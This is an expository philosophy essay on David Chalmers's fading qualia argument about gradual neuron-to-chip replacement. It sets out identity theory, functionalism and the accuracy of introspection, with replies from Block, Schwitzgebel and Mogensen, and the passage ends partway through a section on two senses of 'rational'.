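# Accepting Fading Qualia: Can Experience Dim While Behavior and Reports Stay the Same?

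## Identity theory and the gradual replacement of neurons

Fading qualia are conscious experiences that grow dimmer and finally vanish while the person keeps behaving, talking and reasoning exactly as before. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the ache of a headache. Nobody has observed a case of fading qualia, and nobody could from the outside, since by stipulation nothing outward changes. The idea is part of a thought experiment in which someone replaces a person's neurons, a few at a time, with silicon chips that do the same work. David Chalmers (1995) named the idea in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* and used it to argue against philosophers who think that experience depends on the brain's biological material.

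Identity theorists seem to face an awkward consequence. If experience is a kind of brain state, a person whose neurons have all been replaced by chips should have none, and a person with half of them replaced should presumably have less than before. The half-replaced person would then be badly wrong about his own mind while thinking perfectly well. Chalmers finds that too implausible to accept. Some philosophers accept it, and point to people who already seem to be wrong about their own experience, such as blind patients who deny that they are blind.

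### Experience and cognitive access

Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like for a subject to be in a state, such as how wine tastes to the person drinking it. The philosopher Ned Block admits that nobody can define it further and that one can only point to examples. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, distinguishes it from cognitive access, which is easier to define. Cognitive access is the availability of a state for thought, decision, report and the control of action.

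Experience and access usually occur together, so it takes some effort to tell them apart. Block's example is a jackhammer outside the window during an intense conversation. You suddenly notice it and realize that it has been going for some time. If you were hearing it all along, you had the experience before you had access to it. Block grants that this is an anecdote and that the sense of having heard the noise earlier may be a false memory, so the example does more to illustrate the distinction than to prove that the two ever occur separately. In a January 2026 podcast conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, he called it a real empirical possibility that simple animals have experience with very little cognition, and that machines have access with no experience.

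### The brain state and the job it does

Type identity theory is the view that each type of experience is identical to a type of brain state, as water is identical to H2O. U. T. Place, J. J. C. Smart and Herbert Feigl gave it its modern form in the 1950s. Their claim is stronger than the claim that brain states cause or accompany experiences. Water and H2O are one substance, which people knew as water long before chemists could describe it as H2O.

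Block, in *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness* (2009), calls this view the biological theory and works through one candidate identity. MT+ is an area of the visual cortex whose cells respond to movement, with different cells responding to different directions. On this proposal, the experience of seeing a certain kind of motion is a brain state that includes a certain sort of activity in MT+. Damage to the area can leave people unable to experience that kind of motion. The area is active during the motion aftereffect, the illusory drift that people see in a still scene after staring at a waterfall. Magnetic pulses that disturb MT+ disrupt the aftereffect and can also make people see moving flashes that aren't there.

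Block thinks the brain state includes more than activity in MT+. Some activations there are too weak to influence the subject's choices, others guide choices without being conscious, and nobody supposes that a slice of visual cortex in a bottle would see anything. The rest of the state may include feedback from MT+ to earlier visual areas, or active connections between the cortex and the top of the brain stem. Block also expects later science to overturn any current theory of visual experience. The example therefore shows the form of an identity claim and leaves the details open.

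Such evidence is also limited because it links motion experience to MT+ in human beings, who all have the same sort of brain. It cannot show whether the experience goes with the tissue or with the function the tissue performs, because in every subject tested the tissue performs that function.

Functionalists identify a mental state with a causal role, defined by what causes the state, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. Whatever plays the role is its realizer. In Block's example, an electronic circuit, a system of relays, and a set of gears and pulleys can all add, though they are different realizers. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) describes the familiar view that results, on which the hardware does not matter "except in practical terms" and a computer could have the organization of a human mind without containing any proteins or DNA.

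For example, the global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars and developed by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, holds that perceptual information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all the mechanisms of reasoning, report and decision. Block observes that nothing in the model requires the signals to be electrochemical, so silicon could run it as well as neurons could. Biological theorists reply that broadcasting is a function of consciousness, and that the nature of consciousness may depend on how the brain does the broadcasting. Signals in the brain change from an electrical code to a chemical one and back, and Block thinks it would be foolish to assume that this conversion is irrelevant to experience.

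That suggestion is central to the current version of the view. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (published in 2025, and in the 2026 volume of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*), Block distinguishes the computations a brain performs from the "subcomputational" processes that carry them out. He argues that researchers have neglected the possibility that consciousness requires some of these processes. His leading candidate is electrochemical processing, partly on evolutionary grounds. Comb jellies have, at one stage at least, a purely electrical nervous system, and by his account their line did not lead to more complex animals, whereas the electrochemical line led to us. He told Carroll that the electrochemical idea is "really just a speculation" and that the evidence on early animals is in flux. He puts the odds between the computational and biological sides at fifty-fifty.

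Block cares about the mechanism, not the material as such. Neurons that ran on different ions, or on some quite different chemistry, might support experience just as well if their mechanisms were similar. A chip would worry him because it gets the same result by another kind of process. His claim is also weaker than the old identity theory. Place and Smart held that the brain state *is* the experience, which makes it both necessary and sufficient, while Block's 2025 proposal is only that some biological mechanism may be necessary. Necessity is enough for the replacement story, because the story is about taking the mechanism away.

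Critics want to know what the mechanism contributes. The blogger SelfAwarePatterns, in *Does consciousness require biology* (2025), objects that any realizer Block names will itself play some causal role at a lower level, so the dispute may be over which layer of function is crucial. Block replies that if you keep going down, you must eventually reach something that is not computation. Even if he is right, he has not explained why experience should depend on the lower layer, and he says that finding an explanation would take a breakthrough.

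### Functional isomorphs

To separate role from realizer, we need two systems that match in every relevant role but differ in what fills it. Chalmers calls such systems functional isomorphs. To specify a functional organization, you list its components, the possible states of each, and the rules that determine each component's next state and the system's output. The rule for component $i$ has the form $s_i' = f_i(s_1, \dots, s_n, x)$, where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the present states of all the components, $s_i'$ is the next state of component $i$, and $x$ is the input. The specification leaves out what the components are made of. A physical system realizes the organization if it divides into parts whose causal relations mirror those rules.

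Any system has many functional organizations, depending on the level of detail at which it is described. If the brain is described as two hemispheres with a handful of states each, all sorts of things might share its organization. Chalmers therefore requires a description detailed enough to fix all the system's behavior and its dispositions to behave, and he thinks the level of single neurons will probably do. He adds that the two systems must be in corresponding states at the time, or your sleeping twin might count as your isomorph.

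Isomorphs do and say the same things in the same circumstances. Whether they also judge the same things depends on what a judgment is. On a functional view, the causal role of a subject's internal states fixes what the subject judges, so isomorphs make the same judgments. Someone can hold this view of judgment and still be an identity theorist about experience.

Chalmers concludes that, under the actual laws of nature, systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences. He calls this the principle of organizational invariance. It is weaker than functionalism because he does not claim that experience is identical to organization.

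### The replacement series

Stories about replacing neurons predate Chalmers's version. Zenon Pylyshyn wrote in 1980 that if chips with the right input-output function replaced your brain cells, you would probably "just keep right on speaking exactly as you are doing now."

The thought experiment begins with an ordinary human being, Chalmers himself, whom we can call Dave. A surgeon replaces one of his neurons with a chip. Tiny transducers on the chip convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that used to reach the neuron into a digital signal, the chip computes on that signal, and other devices convert the result into the electrical and chemical output that the neuron would have produced. In the notation above, one part of the brain now has a different physical makeup but the same $f_i$.

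Next the surgeon replaces a neighboring neuron. The two chips can now exchange digital signals directly, so the surgeon can remove the transducers between them. As the patch of silicon grows, biochemical interactions remain only at its edges, where chips connect to living cells. If glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, turn out to matter to the organization, the surgeon replaces them with chips too. Eventually no neurons are left. Throughout the process, the chips are connected to a body, receiving input from its senses and moving its limbs. Chalmers calls the final system Robot. Robot and all the intermediate systems are functional isomorphs of Dave.

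Several philosophers doubt that anyone could make such chips. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Rosa Cao (2022) argues that neurons do far more than pass on all-or-nothing electrical pulses, and that the brain's signaling is so entangled with its metabolism that very few materials could do everything it does. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, Godfrey-Smith suggests that experience may depend on rhythmic electrical oscillations across the membranes of living cells, which artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce. Block has similar doubts, though he told Carroll that there might be "some silicon way of doing it."

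They may well be right, but Chalmers could still ask whether a silicon isomorph of Dave, if there were one, would have Dave's experiences. Cao herself notes that her argument is compatible with organizational invariance, which is a claim about what follows from having the same organization, not about how many materials could have it. Godfrey-Smith does not disagree with Chalmers about the conditional question. As he understands the biological view, it does not imply that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in consciousness because of their materials. So he does not have to explain what happens to a half-replaced subject whose experience differs from Dave's. An identity theorist who thinks that the neural realizer counts in its own right does have to explain this. This theorist cannot avoid the problem by saying that the surgery is impossible, because a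 claim about what experience *is* has consequences even for cases that nobody can build, just as the claim that water is H2O implies that a clear, drinkable liquid with some other chemistry is not water.

If we grant that such chips are possible, identity theory implies that Robot has no experiences, even though it talks as if it does. The theory identifies each type of experience with a type of brain state, and those brain states are states of neural tissue, which Robot lacks. Early identity theorists were already committed to something like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports that Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1967 that they took their identities to hold by natural law, so any creature physically capable of pain would have to be capable of the same physical-chemical state. The conclusion about Robot depends on describing the brain state in biological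 terms. If a theorist described it so abstractly that chips could also be in it, Robot would have experiences, and the theory would differ little from functionalism.

Robot alone is not much of a problem for identity theory, since many people find it easy to believe that a machine could talk about its headaches and feel nothing. But a series of very small changes leads from Dave, who does have headaches, to Robot, so if Robot feels nothing, experience must disappear somewhere along the way. It might vanish all at once with the loss of one neuron. There might instead be a stretch, as some philosophers prefer to say, in which there is no fact of the matter about whether any experience is left. Or it might fade, in which case someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has much less experience than Dave but says exactly the same things about it.

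## Joe at the basketball game: Chalmers's charge

Chalmers introduced Joe to get past a deadlock in the debate about silicon isomorphs, where philosophers had mostly traded intuitions about strange systems. Block had imagined the people of China organized so that each did the work of a neuron, and thought it bizarre to suppose that the population as a whole would have experiences. Chalmers replies that it seems just as bizarre that a hundred billion suitably organized neurons should have experiences, and yet they do. He expects the replacement story to do better because it concerns someone only partway to becoming such a system, who still has half of a human brain.

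### The argument in steps

Chalmers argues by reductio. He assumes what his opponent believes and draws out consequences that he thinks are too implausible to accept. Here he assumes that absent qualia are naturally possible, meaning that the actual laws of nature allow a functional isomorph of a conscious being to have no experience at all. Natural possibility is narrower than logical possibility. *The Conscious Mind*, his 1996 book that restates the argument and answers objections, gives the example of a plate that flies upward when released in a vacuum. The description contains no contradiction, but the laws of nature forbid it.

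Put in terms of the replacement series, the argument of 1995 and 1996 runs as follows:

1. Suppose that absent qualia are naturally possible, so that Robot could exist as a silicon isomorph of Dave with no experience.
2. Then there could be a series of functional isomorphs leading from Dave to Robot, with only a tiny physical difference between neighbors.
3. Dave has rich experience and Robot has none, so along the series experience either fades or vanishes at a single step.
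4. It is very implausible that rich experience vanishes at a single step.
5. If experience fades, someone in the middle of the series is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
6. It is very implausible that there could be such a person.
7. So it is very implausible that absent qualia are naturally possible. If Robot existed, he would be conscious.

*Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a 2018 course handout by the philosopher Jeff Speaks, gives a shorter version of the argument. If absent qualia are empirically possible, then so are fading qualia; fading qualia are not empirically possible; so absent qualia are not either. This version is easier to remember, but its first premise holds only if sudden loss of qualia has been ruled out, and Speaks has to argue for that separately.

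Chalmers does not claim to have proved his conclusion. He thinks proof is too much to ask for here, since nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being in the world. He compares Joe to Schrödinger's cat, which did not settle how to interpret quantum mechanics but which every interpretation has to address. The conclusion is therefore only as secure as the judgments that fading and sudden loss are unlikely. Someone who gave fading a probability of 10 percent and sudden loss 2 percent, and who saw no other way for absent qualia to be possible, could give absent qualia at most 12 percent. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen tries to defeat the argument in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), but he still calls it perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of.

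An opponent might accept Dave and Robot but deny that any system between them could exist. Each chip bordering living tissue has to release real chemicals, and the skull may not have room for the supplies. Chalmers answers that the supplies could be tiny, since the isomorphism needs to last only a few seconds, and that we could imagine an enlarged brain. He also thinks that gradual replacement will surely be possible between some pairs of systems, and that it would be arbitrary to say organization fixes experience only for those.

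Chalmers argues against sudden loss. If replacing one neuron with a chip could eliminate a full field of experience, a surgeon could swap the two back and forth and make the whole field blink on and off. Any particular point for the loss, such as when 50 or 25 percent of the neurons remain, looks arbitrary. We could also replace the crucial neuron a few molecules at a time, and then replacing just a few molecules would have to eliminate the whole field. Chalmers says this would require "brute discontinuities in the laws of nature" of a kind found nowhere else.

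Chalmers considers the reply that in some nonlinear systems a small change in one quantity produces a large change in another. He answers that the dependence is still continuous, so the second quantity passes through the values in between, and experience would again fade. Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, also rejects sudden loss, partly on the empirical ground that a difference of a single neuron rarely has a dramatic effect in the brain unless it cascades into larger differences. Other philosophers defend sudden loss, or deny that there is always a fact about whether experience remains, but most of the dispute has been about Joe.

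### What Joe experiences

Dave is at a basketball game. Fans are shouting, the players wear bright red and yellow uniforms, the air smells of junk food, and he has a throbbing headache. Joe, who has Dave's brain with about half the neurons replaced, is at the same game. He sees the red as a tepid pink, hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels only the mildest twinge instead of the headache.

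Chalmers chooses these details to have something definite to discuss. He allows that Joe's colors might have darkened almost to black, or that his experience might have changed in some way we cannot conceive. But unless the experiences vanish suddenly, they must stop being bright before they stop altogether. Their variety must also shrink gradually. Dave's experience contains many slightly different reds, and if those differences don't all disappear together, Joe must have lost many of them, so several shades that look different to Dave look the same to Joe.

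Joe still behaves exactly like Dave. He exclaims about the glaring uniforms, complains about the noise, and claims to see many subtly different reds. He can tell the reds apart, because his visual system still responds differently to slightly different wavelengths. If you gave him paint samples, he would sort them as Dave would, even those that look identical to him.

Schwitzgebel doubts that pink is the right way to picture faded experience. A pink experience presents a different color from a red one, but it is not obviously any less of an experience. He thinks borderline consciousness may be impossible to imagine, and he does not press the complaint. Still, his complaint shows that the pink uniforms are only a stand-in for faded experience. The charge against Joe requires only that his experience be much poorer than he says it is, whatever that poorer experience is like.

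If judgment is understood functionally, Joe judges whatever Dave judges, so he sincerely believes he has the vivid experiences he reports. He has no private sense that something has gone missing.

Joe could not find out by introspection either. Suppose Joe and Dave are both identity theorists, and the surgeon tells Joe that half his neurons are gone. Joe may infer that his experience has faded, but he will be as inclined as ever to call the uniforms dazzling, and his theory will be his only reason to resist that inclination. If the surgeon falsely told Dave the same thing, Dave would reason the same way and wrongly conclude that his own experience had faded.

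Robot makes the same claims as Joe, and they are further from the truth, but Chalmers finds Robot's error easier to accept. If Robot has no experiences, he says, there is in a sense "nobody in there to be wrong." Joe is conscious, and he is wrong about experiences he is actually having.

### The size of the error

A simple illustration shows how the error grows. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure vividness on such a scale. Suppose that the brain has $N$ neurons, with $N$ equal to 100 billion, and that the vividness of experience falls evenly from 1 to 0 as the surgeon replaces them. After $k$ replacements the actual vividness is

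$$v_k = 1 - \frac{k}{N}.$$

The subject's reported vividness stays at 1 throughout because function does not change. The error is the reported vividness minus the actual vividness, $1 - v_k = k/N$.

| Neurons replaced | Actual vividness | Reported vividness | Error | Reported divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Dave) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A quarter | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Half (Joe) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
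| Three quarters | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 4 |
| All (Robot) | 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined |

Each replacement lowers vividness by one part in 100 billion. If a person needed a drop of 0.01 to tell two experiences apart, a noticeable change would take a billion replacements. The small size of each step doesn't explain why Joe misses the overall change, though. People can miss the fading of daylight from one minute to the next, but someone reading at dusk eventually notices that she can no longer make out the page, and she remembers that an hour ago she could.

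Joe never reaches that point, because noticing a difference and comparing the present with a memory are brain processes, and the chips carry them on unchanged. Even if the surgeon replaced half of Dave's brain overnight, Dave would wake up, look around, and report that nothing had changed. The steps are small for another reason, to make it implausible that experience vanishes at any one of them.

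The argument also doesn't require vividness to fall evenly. Vividness starts at 1 and ends at 0, so if no single drop is larger than some small amount $d$, then for every level in between, some member of the series has vividness within $d$ of it. If experience stays at full strength until 90 percent of the neurons are gone and then declines quickly, there is still a half-vivid subject, but it comes late in the series. So the opponent has to accept either a large drop somewhere or subjects at every level of fading, provided that each member of the series has some definite degree of vividness.

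### Why this is not a slippery slope

People often take the replacement story for a version of the sorites, an ancient paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap leaves a heap, so repeating the step leads to the false conclusion that a single grain is a heap. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out the replacement argument in this form. The surgeon replaces one neuron, the change is negligible, and so consciousness stays the same. He repeats the step until no neurons are left, and therefore the silicon brain is conscious.

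If that were the argument, it would be a bad one. In the illustration above, every step except the last leads from one conscious subject to another, and the last takes vividness from one part in 100 billion to nothing. Many such negligible changes add up to a complete loss.

In the book, Chalmers sets out almost the same chain of steps in order to deny that it is his argument. He says that sorites arguments treat a continuum as all-or-nothing, whereas he accepts that experience might lie on a continuum. He rules out a large drop from rich experience to none at one small step. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers's argument is not a sorites. Chalmers grants for the sake of argument that experience could fade to nothing, so he allows that a single replacement might take someone from faint, badly degraded experience to none. He objects to the continuum because it would include people like Joe.

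### The accuracy premise

Chalmers's argument then depends on why there could not be people like Joe. He regards it as a fact about conscious beings that a subject who is rational and attentive, has the necessary concepts, and has no functional disorder will generally judge its own experience correctly. This can be called the accuracy premise.

The conditions of Chalmers's charge exclude many ordinary mistakes. Someone absorbed in a conversation may be wrong about whether she has been hearing the jackhammer outside, but she is distracted. A small child may lack the concepts to describe what he feels. Chalmers also excludes patients who deny their own blindness, because he thinks they are no longer fully rational. Once the mechanisms that form beliefs break down, he says, a person might just as well believe that he is Napoleon. None of this applies to Joe, who is paying attention to the game,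 talks sensibly, and draws the same inferences as Dave. Speaks is a little more guarded, calling Joe fully rational "in one sense at least," and Block denies that Joe is free of functional disorder.

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers grants that fading qualia are logically possible, because there is no contradiction in describing a system so wrong about its own experience. He treats the accuracy of introspection as an empirical regularity, as Mogensen also emphasizes. He isn't claiming that having an experience and judging it correctly are the same thing, or that the concept of experience guarantees accuracy. The premise has the same standing as the claim that plates fall when you drop them, which we know from watching things fall.

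It should therefore have observations to support it, and Chalmers says that conscious beings are generally accurate in every case we are familiar with. But to deal with denied blindness, he needs the stronger claim that *no* rational system with unimpaired mechanisms could be massively mistaken. The general claim allows exceptions, so it would not by itself exclude Joe, though he would be a very large exception.

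The evidence also has the same gap as the evidence linking motion experience to MT+. Every subject we have observed has a brain made of neurons, so we can't tell whether judgment would stay accurate if something else replaced the neurons and performed the same function. Chalmers has to extend the regularity to a case unlike any of these.

Chalmers does have a reason for extending the pattern to Joe. If Joe existed, experience and cognition would be completely dissociated in a being whose mind was working well, and Chalmers sees little reason to think that consciousness is so "ill-behaved." Scientists normally prefer the simpler pattern, and that gives his argument some support. It probably gives less support for an identity theorist, who already has a reason to expect the pattern to break once someone starts replacing brain tissue.

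Everyday life does contain cases of fading experience, but Chalmers explains why they don't help his opponent. Experience fades as you fall asleep, but so do your other capacities, and you don't believe that you are wide awake and having intense experiences. (If you start to dream, he adds, you very likely are having intense experiences.) Dogs have poorer color experience than we do, and they are correspondingly worse at telling colors apart. If we traced evolution back from people to trilobites, we would presumably find experience and abilities declining together. In all these cases function declines with experience, whereas Joe's function stays the same as his experience fades, so he can still tell apart reds that a dog would confuse.

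The premise also explains why Chalmers needs Joe to be an isomorph and not just a good imitation. A critic might say that the argument proves too much, because a similar series could connect Dave to any system that merely behaves like him, such as Block's imaginary machine that looks up every response in a giant table. The argument would then show that the machine is conscious, which few people believe. Chalmers answers that a system can match Dave's behavior without sharing his judgments, as a perfect actor does. The members of such a series might not be wrong about their experience, because they might not have judged anything about it. He also sees no way to get from a brain to a look-up table in small steps that preserve behavior, and if the steps are large, a sudden loss of experience is no longer so implausible.

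### Searle's trapped subject

In a passage that Chalmers quotes from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle imagines a different outcome. As the chips go in, your experience shrinks and you realize that you are going blind. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what you see. You want to shout that you can't see anything, but you hear your own voice report a red object, and you can't stop it. Searle's subject has fading qualia and knows it, although his spoken reports are false. Chalmers replies that the system has no room for this knowledge. Amazement, the wish to cry out, and the belief that you are going blind would all be new mental states, and unless a very strong form of dualism is true, some process in the system must correspond to them. The remaining neurons can't provide that process, since they are doing just what they did when they helped to support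 the thought that this was a nice basketball game. Searle surely doesn't mean that the chips provide it. That leaves some magical interaction between chips and neurons that never shows up in anything the system does.

The reply is convincing if beliefs depend on the organization that Dave's and Joe's brains share. Someone could still hold that the same pattern of activity amounts to one belief in neurons and a different one in silicon. Chalmers finds this absurdly arbitrary, since in one material the same organization would amount to delight at the colors, and in the other to dismay. An identity theorist about experience doesn't need to defend this view. She can accept a functional account of belief, give up Searle's idea of a trapped subject, and say that Joe has false beliefs.

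### The reply Chalmers leaves open

The argument extends beyond silicon. In *The Conscious Mind* Chalmers starts with the silicon brain, spreads it over many square miles, and slows it down until people could keep up with the signals. People then replace the chips one at a time, until a whole population does the work of Dave's neurons. The system is an isomorph of Dave at every stage, so the reasoning about fading and sudden loss still applies, and Chalmers concludes that the population would support experience just as a brain does. In the 1995 paper he also has the workers take over one another's tasks until a single person does everything, keeping written records of each component's state. The system as a whole would then have the experiences, though that person need not share them.

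So the accuracy premise also commits its defenders to some surprising conclusions. Some readers will find a conscious system of paper records harder to believe in than Joe, and for them the argument's comparison of plausibility may favor Joe. Chalmers would answer that our intuitions about which systems could be conscious are unreliable, since nobody would have predicted that gray matter could be.

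Chalmers says in both works that an opponent's only tenable response is to accept either fading qualia, along with the possibility that a rational, conscious being could be massively mistaken about its own experience, or sudden loss, along with the break it would make in the laws of nature. He doesn't like either choice, and he thinks a further thought experiment, in which someone switches back and forth between neurons and chips, will make acceptance harder still. But in 1996 he says that this response, unlike the other objections he has answered, "is not obviously wrong."

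## Why an identity theorist can accept Joe's error

Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, defends accepting fading qualia. He thinks experience depends on the brain's biological machinery, so he expects it to fade as chips replace neurons. Like Chalmers, he rules out sudden loss, since he knows of no accepted model of any brain process in which the loss of one neuron has massive effects. He therefore accepts Joe's error. Block admits that this is counterintuitive, but he thinks that merely pointing this out is not an argument.

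Block expects a loss of experience because neurons do more than fire. In the worm *C. elegans*, two long neurons fire when something touches the worm harshly, and the worm escapes. The same neurons also help it sense its body's position by releasing a chemical without firing. A chip might simulate what the chemical does, but Block thinks that simulated conscious processing may not be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm is not wet. A functionalist would say that experience is more like arithmetic, since simulating a sum still produces a sum.

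Chalmers objects that Joe's existence would imply a strong dissociation between consciousness and cognition. Block thinks such a dissociation is possible, and he connects this with the main thesis of his book, that perception and thought differ in kind because perception, unlike thought, by its nature represents things in a picture-like way and without concepts. This difference helps him less than he suggests, because Joe's perceptual processing still informs his thinking perfectly, which is how he can sort the paint samples. Joe's experience is dissociated from both his perceptual processing and his thought, and a difference between those two does not make that dissociation any more likely.

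### Whether Joe has a disorder

The charge against Joe applies only if he has no functional disorder. Chalmers calls him healthy because he reasons soundly and because the processes in an isomorph of a healthy man must work as well as the man's own.

Block replies that Joe's introspection is malfunctioning. When a healthy person attends to a pink experience, she normally judges that she is seeing something pink. Joe has a pink experience but judges that he is seeing something bright red, and he would insistently deny that it was pink. By a standard that includes what experiences are like, Joe's mind is malfunctioning, even though it is as normal as Dave's in its causes and effects. Block sees no neutral reason to prefer the purely causal standard.

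He thinks Chalmers's reason would have to be functionalism. If function determines what a subject experiences, a subject who functions normally has normal experiences, and a disorder could only be a failure of function. But the argument was supposed to settle whether function determines experience. Chalmers is not a functionalist in the strict sense, but the objection still applies, because he assumes from the start that only organization matters to whether introspection is working.

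Block considers a reply Chalmers could give. "Functional disorder" might stand for a list of conditions that make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, and Joe has none of the familiar ones. But Joe's condition also makes introspection unreliable, and Block sees no neutral reason to leave it off the list. He also thinks everyday life is a poor guide to what belongs on the list, since it would not have led us to expect the patients he mentions, who insist that a paralyzed arm is moving. He thinks we should instead find out how experiences produce judgments, and then see what can interrupt the process.

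Mogensen finds the charge of circularity understandable, but he thinks something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case and would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument. For example, Chalmers could drop the word "disorder" and appeal directly to observed cases, saying that whenever attentive people get their experience badly wrong, their processing differs from that of people who get it right. This doesn't assume that function determines experience.

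If people who are wrong about their experience process information differently, their brains must also differ physically, for instance through injury. Joe's brain differs physically too, because he is missing half his neurons, and a doctor who learned of his error could consider that a possible cause. The repaired argument is no longer circular, but it has the same gap as the accuracy premise, because in every observed case something besides the tissue changes.

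Mogensen adds that some scientific theories suggest that experience and judgment can differ even in people without a disorder. On the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory, activity within limited areas at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, even if the experience isn't available for report, so a healthy person could have experiences that she can't describe. That would weaken the general claim that conscious beings judge their experience accurately, but it gives only indirect support to Joe's case, because she would claim less experience than she has, while Joe claims more than he has.

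Block also argues from a theory he doesn't believe, Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. If they are right, Joe has less experience than Dave because he has fewer microtubules, and he is wrong when he says otherwise. Block thinks they should not regard Joe's error as a refutation. On their theory, microtubule activity causes what people say about their experience in every case we know of. If something else made Joe say the same words, they might well be false.

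If Hameroff and Penrose had overwhelming independent evidence from human brains, most people would probably put up with Joe as an odd consequence of a good theory. Without that evidence, his oddness is a reason to look for another theory. Block says his own proposal, that something about our biology underlies experience, is much vaguer than theirs. Joe doesn't refute Block's proposal, but the proposal gives us less reason to put up with him.

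Block's other comparison is less helpful. He imagines texting himself that he has just run out of milk. The text is evidence that he used to have milk, but it would be misleading if the world had begun a fraction of a second ago with the text already in it. He says that such massive error has no familiar precedent but is not impossible. Chalmers would agree, but he uses nearly the same hypothesis, that the world began five minutes ago, as an example of something logically possible that nobody should take seriously as an empirical possibility. An identity theorist who accepts Joe wants his error to be more believable than that, so she needs a reason to expect it.

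### What introspection has to go on

Eric Schwitzgebel gives the identity theorist a way to explain Joe's error in two posts, from 2022 and 2024, both titled *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. Suppose that the brain has an introspection module, which sends queries to other regions and forms judgments about experience from their replies. A surgeon replaces one of those regions, which normally hosts the experience of thirst, with chips. The chips respond to every input, including the module's query, exactly as the neurons would have, so the module gets the same reply.

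Let $s$ be the reply and $g$ the process that turns it into a judgment $J$. Then

$$s_{\text{Joe}} = s_{\text{Dave}}, \quad \text{so} \quad J_{\text{Joe}} = g(s_{\text{Joe}}) = g(s_{\text{Dave}}) = J_{\text{Dave}}.$$

The chips would lead to the same reports and judgments whether or not they hosted any experience. The subject says that he still feels thirsty, as vividly as ever, and as far as he can tell he has introspected carefully. Nobody designed the chips to fool him. Schwitzgebel regards the error as a straightforward engineering consequence of copying neurons' inputs and outputs. The same explanation applies to the uniforms at the basketball game. If chips have replaced Joe's visual areas, they send forward whatever Dave's visual areas would have sent, so Joe judges that he is seeing bright red.

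An identity theorist can also explain why Dave gets it right. On her view, the neural activity that sends Dave's reply *is* his thirst, so the experience itself causes his judgment. Introspection works in ordinary people because an experience produces the signal, and it fails in Joe because something else does.

Dave doesn't seem to be right only by luck, though a critic might object that he would have made the same judgment if the signal had come from chips. You can recognize a friend by her face even if she has an identical twin who would have fooled you, as long as the twin lives overseas and never visits.

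Schwitzgebel calls the module a cartoon and doubts that real introspection is so tidy. His point requires only that introspection relies on the effects that experiences have elsewhere in the brain, because Joe's chips have the same effects. He adds that if the surgeon replaced the module itself, Joe might not be introspecting at all, at least if introspection has to be a conscious process.

The model predicts what Joe would say if his experience had faded, but it gives no reason to think that his experience would fade. Schwitzgebel favors a conclusion close to Chalmers's, on other grounds. He thinks there are probably many behaviorally sophisticated alien species with bodies very different from ours, and that we are unlikely to be among a lucky few made of the right stuff for consciousness. He also grants that it would be more elegant to treat Dave, Joe and Robot alike, as conscious beings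 who report their experience accurately. But someone who doubts that chips can support experience already suspects that this more elegant view is false.

### Who has to persuade whom

Chalmers's argument is for someone who doubts that Robot has experiences, because anyone who already believes he does doesn't need it. The doubter hears Robot describe his vivid experiences and doesn't believe him. Schwitzgebel thinks she needs a reason to believe Joe, who says the same things.

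In the 2022 post, Schwitzgebel divides doubters by their view of introspection. Those who hold that genuine introspection can't go wrong will say that Robot isn't really introspecting, whatever it sounds like, and will need a reason to think that Joe is. Those who hold that introspection can go wrong will say that Robot may be introspecting badly, and will need a reason to think that Joe isn't. Schwitzgebel thinks Chalmers hasn't given either group the reason it needs.

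In the 2024 version of *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel picks out two subjects who are close together in the replacement series. The first is so near to Robot that if Robot has no experience, this subject has none either. The second is slightly closer to Dave and may have a little experience left. The doubter distrusts the first subject's reports about his experience, so it would be odd for her to be confident in the second's, since the two are physically almost the same and give identical reports. She could extend our trust in Dave down the series or her distrust of Robot up it, and Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the setup that favors either choice.

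Chalmers could answer that his premise applies to Joe, who is conscious, but not to Robot. The thirst example shows why that isn't enough. The subject sees and hears normally and lacks only his thirst, and his other experiences don't alert him to this because the module still gets its usual reply. Being conscious gives him some experiences to be right about, but it doesn't enable him to detect a missing one.

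So Chalmers has to show that accurate introspection would survive the surgery, since he uses that claim against people who have reason to doubt it. The identity theorist has to show that experience depends on neural tissue, and she can't do that by defending the possibility of Joe's error. Chalmers says that accepting fading qualia is much less plausible "other things being equal." If she has good independent evidence for her theory, other things aren't equal, and Joe's error isn't a serious problem for it. Without that evidence, she can say only that Chalmers hasn't refuted her.

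### Two senses of "rational"

Joe also seems hard to accept because Chalmers calls him fully rational. Imagine that scientists remove a woman's brain, keep it alive in a vat, and connect it to a computer that supplies the nerve signals her body would have sent. She believes she is walking through a park. She is wrong about nearly everything around her, but she isn't irrational, because she draws sensible conclusions from the signals she receives. A better reasoner in her position would make the same mistakes.

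Schwitzgebel gives a smaller example. You are looking at a green tree fifty feet away, and someone replaces it with a red tree and a device that turns the red light green before it reaches you. You still judge that the tree is green. Your vision is as good as ever, and the light reaching your eyes is the same as before.

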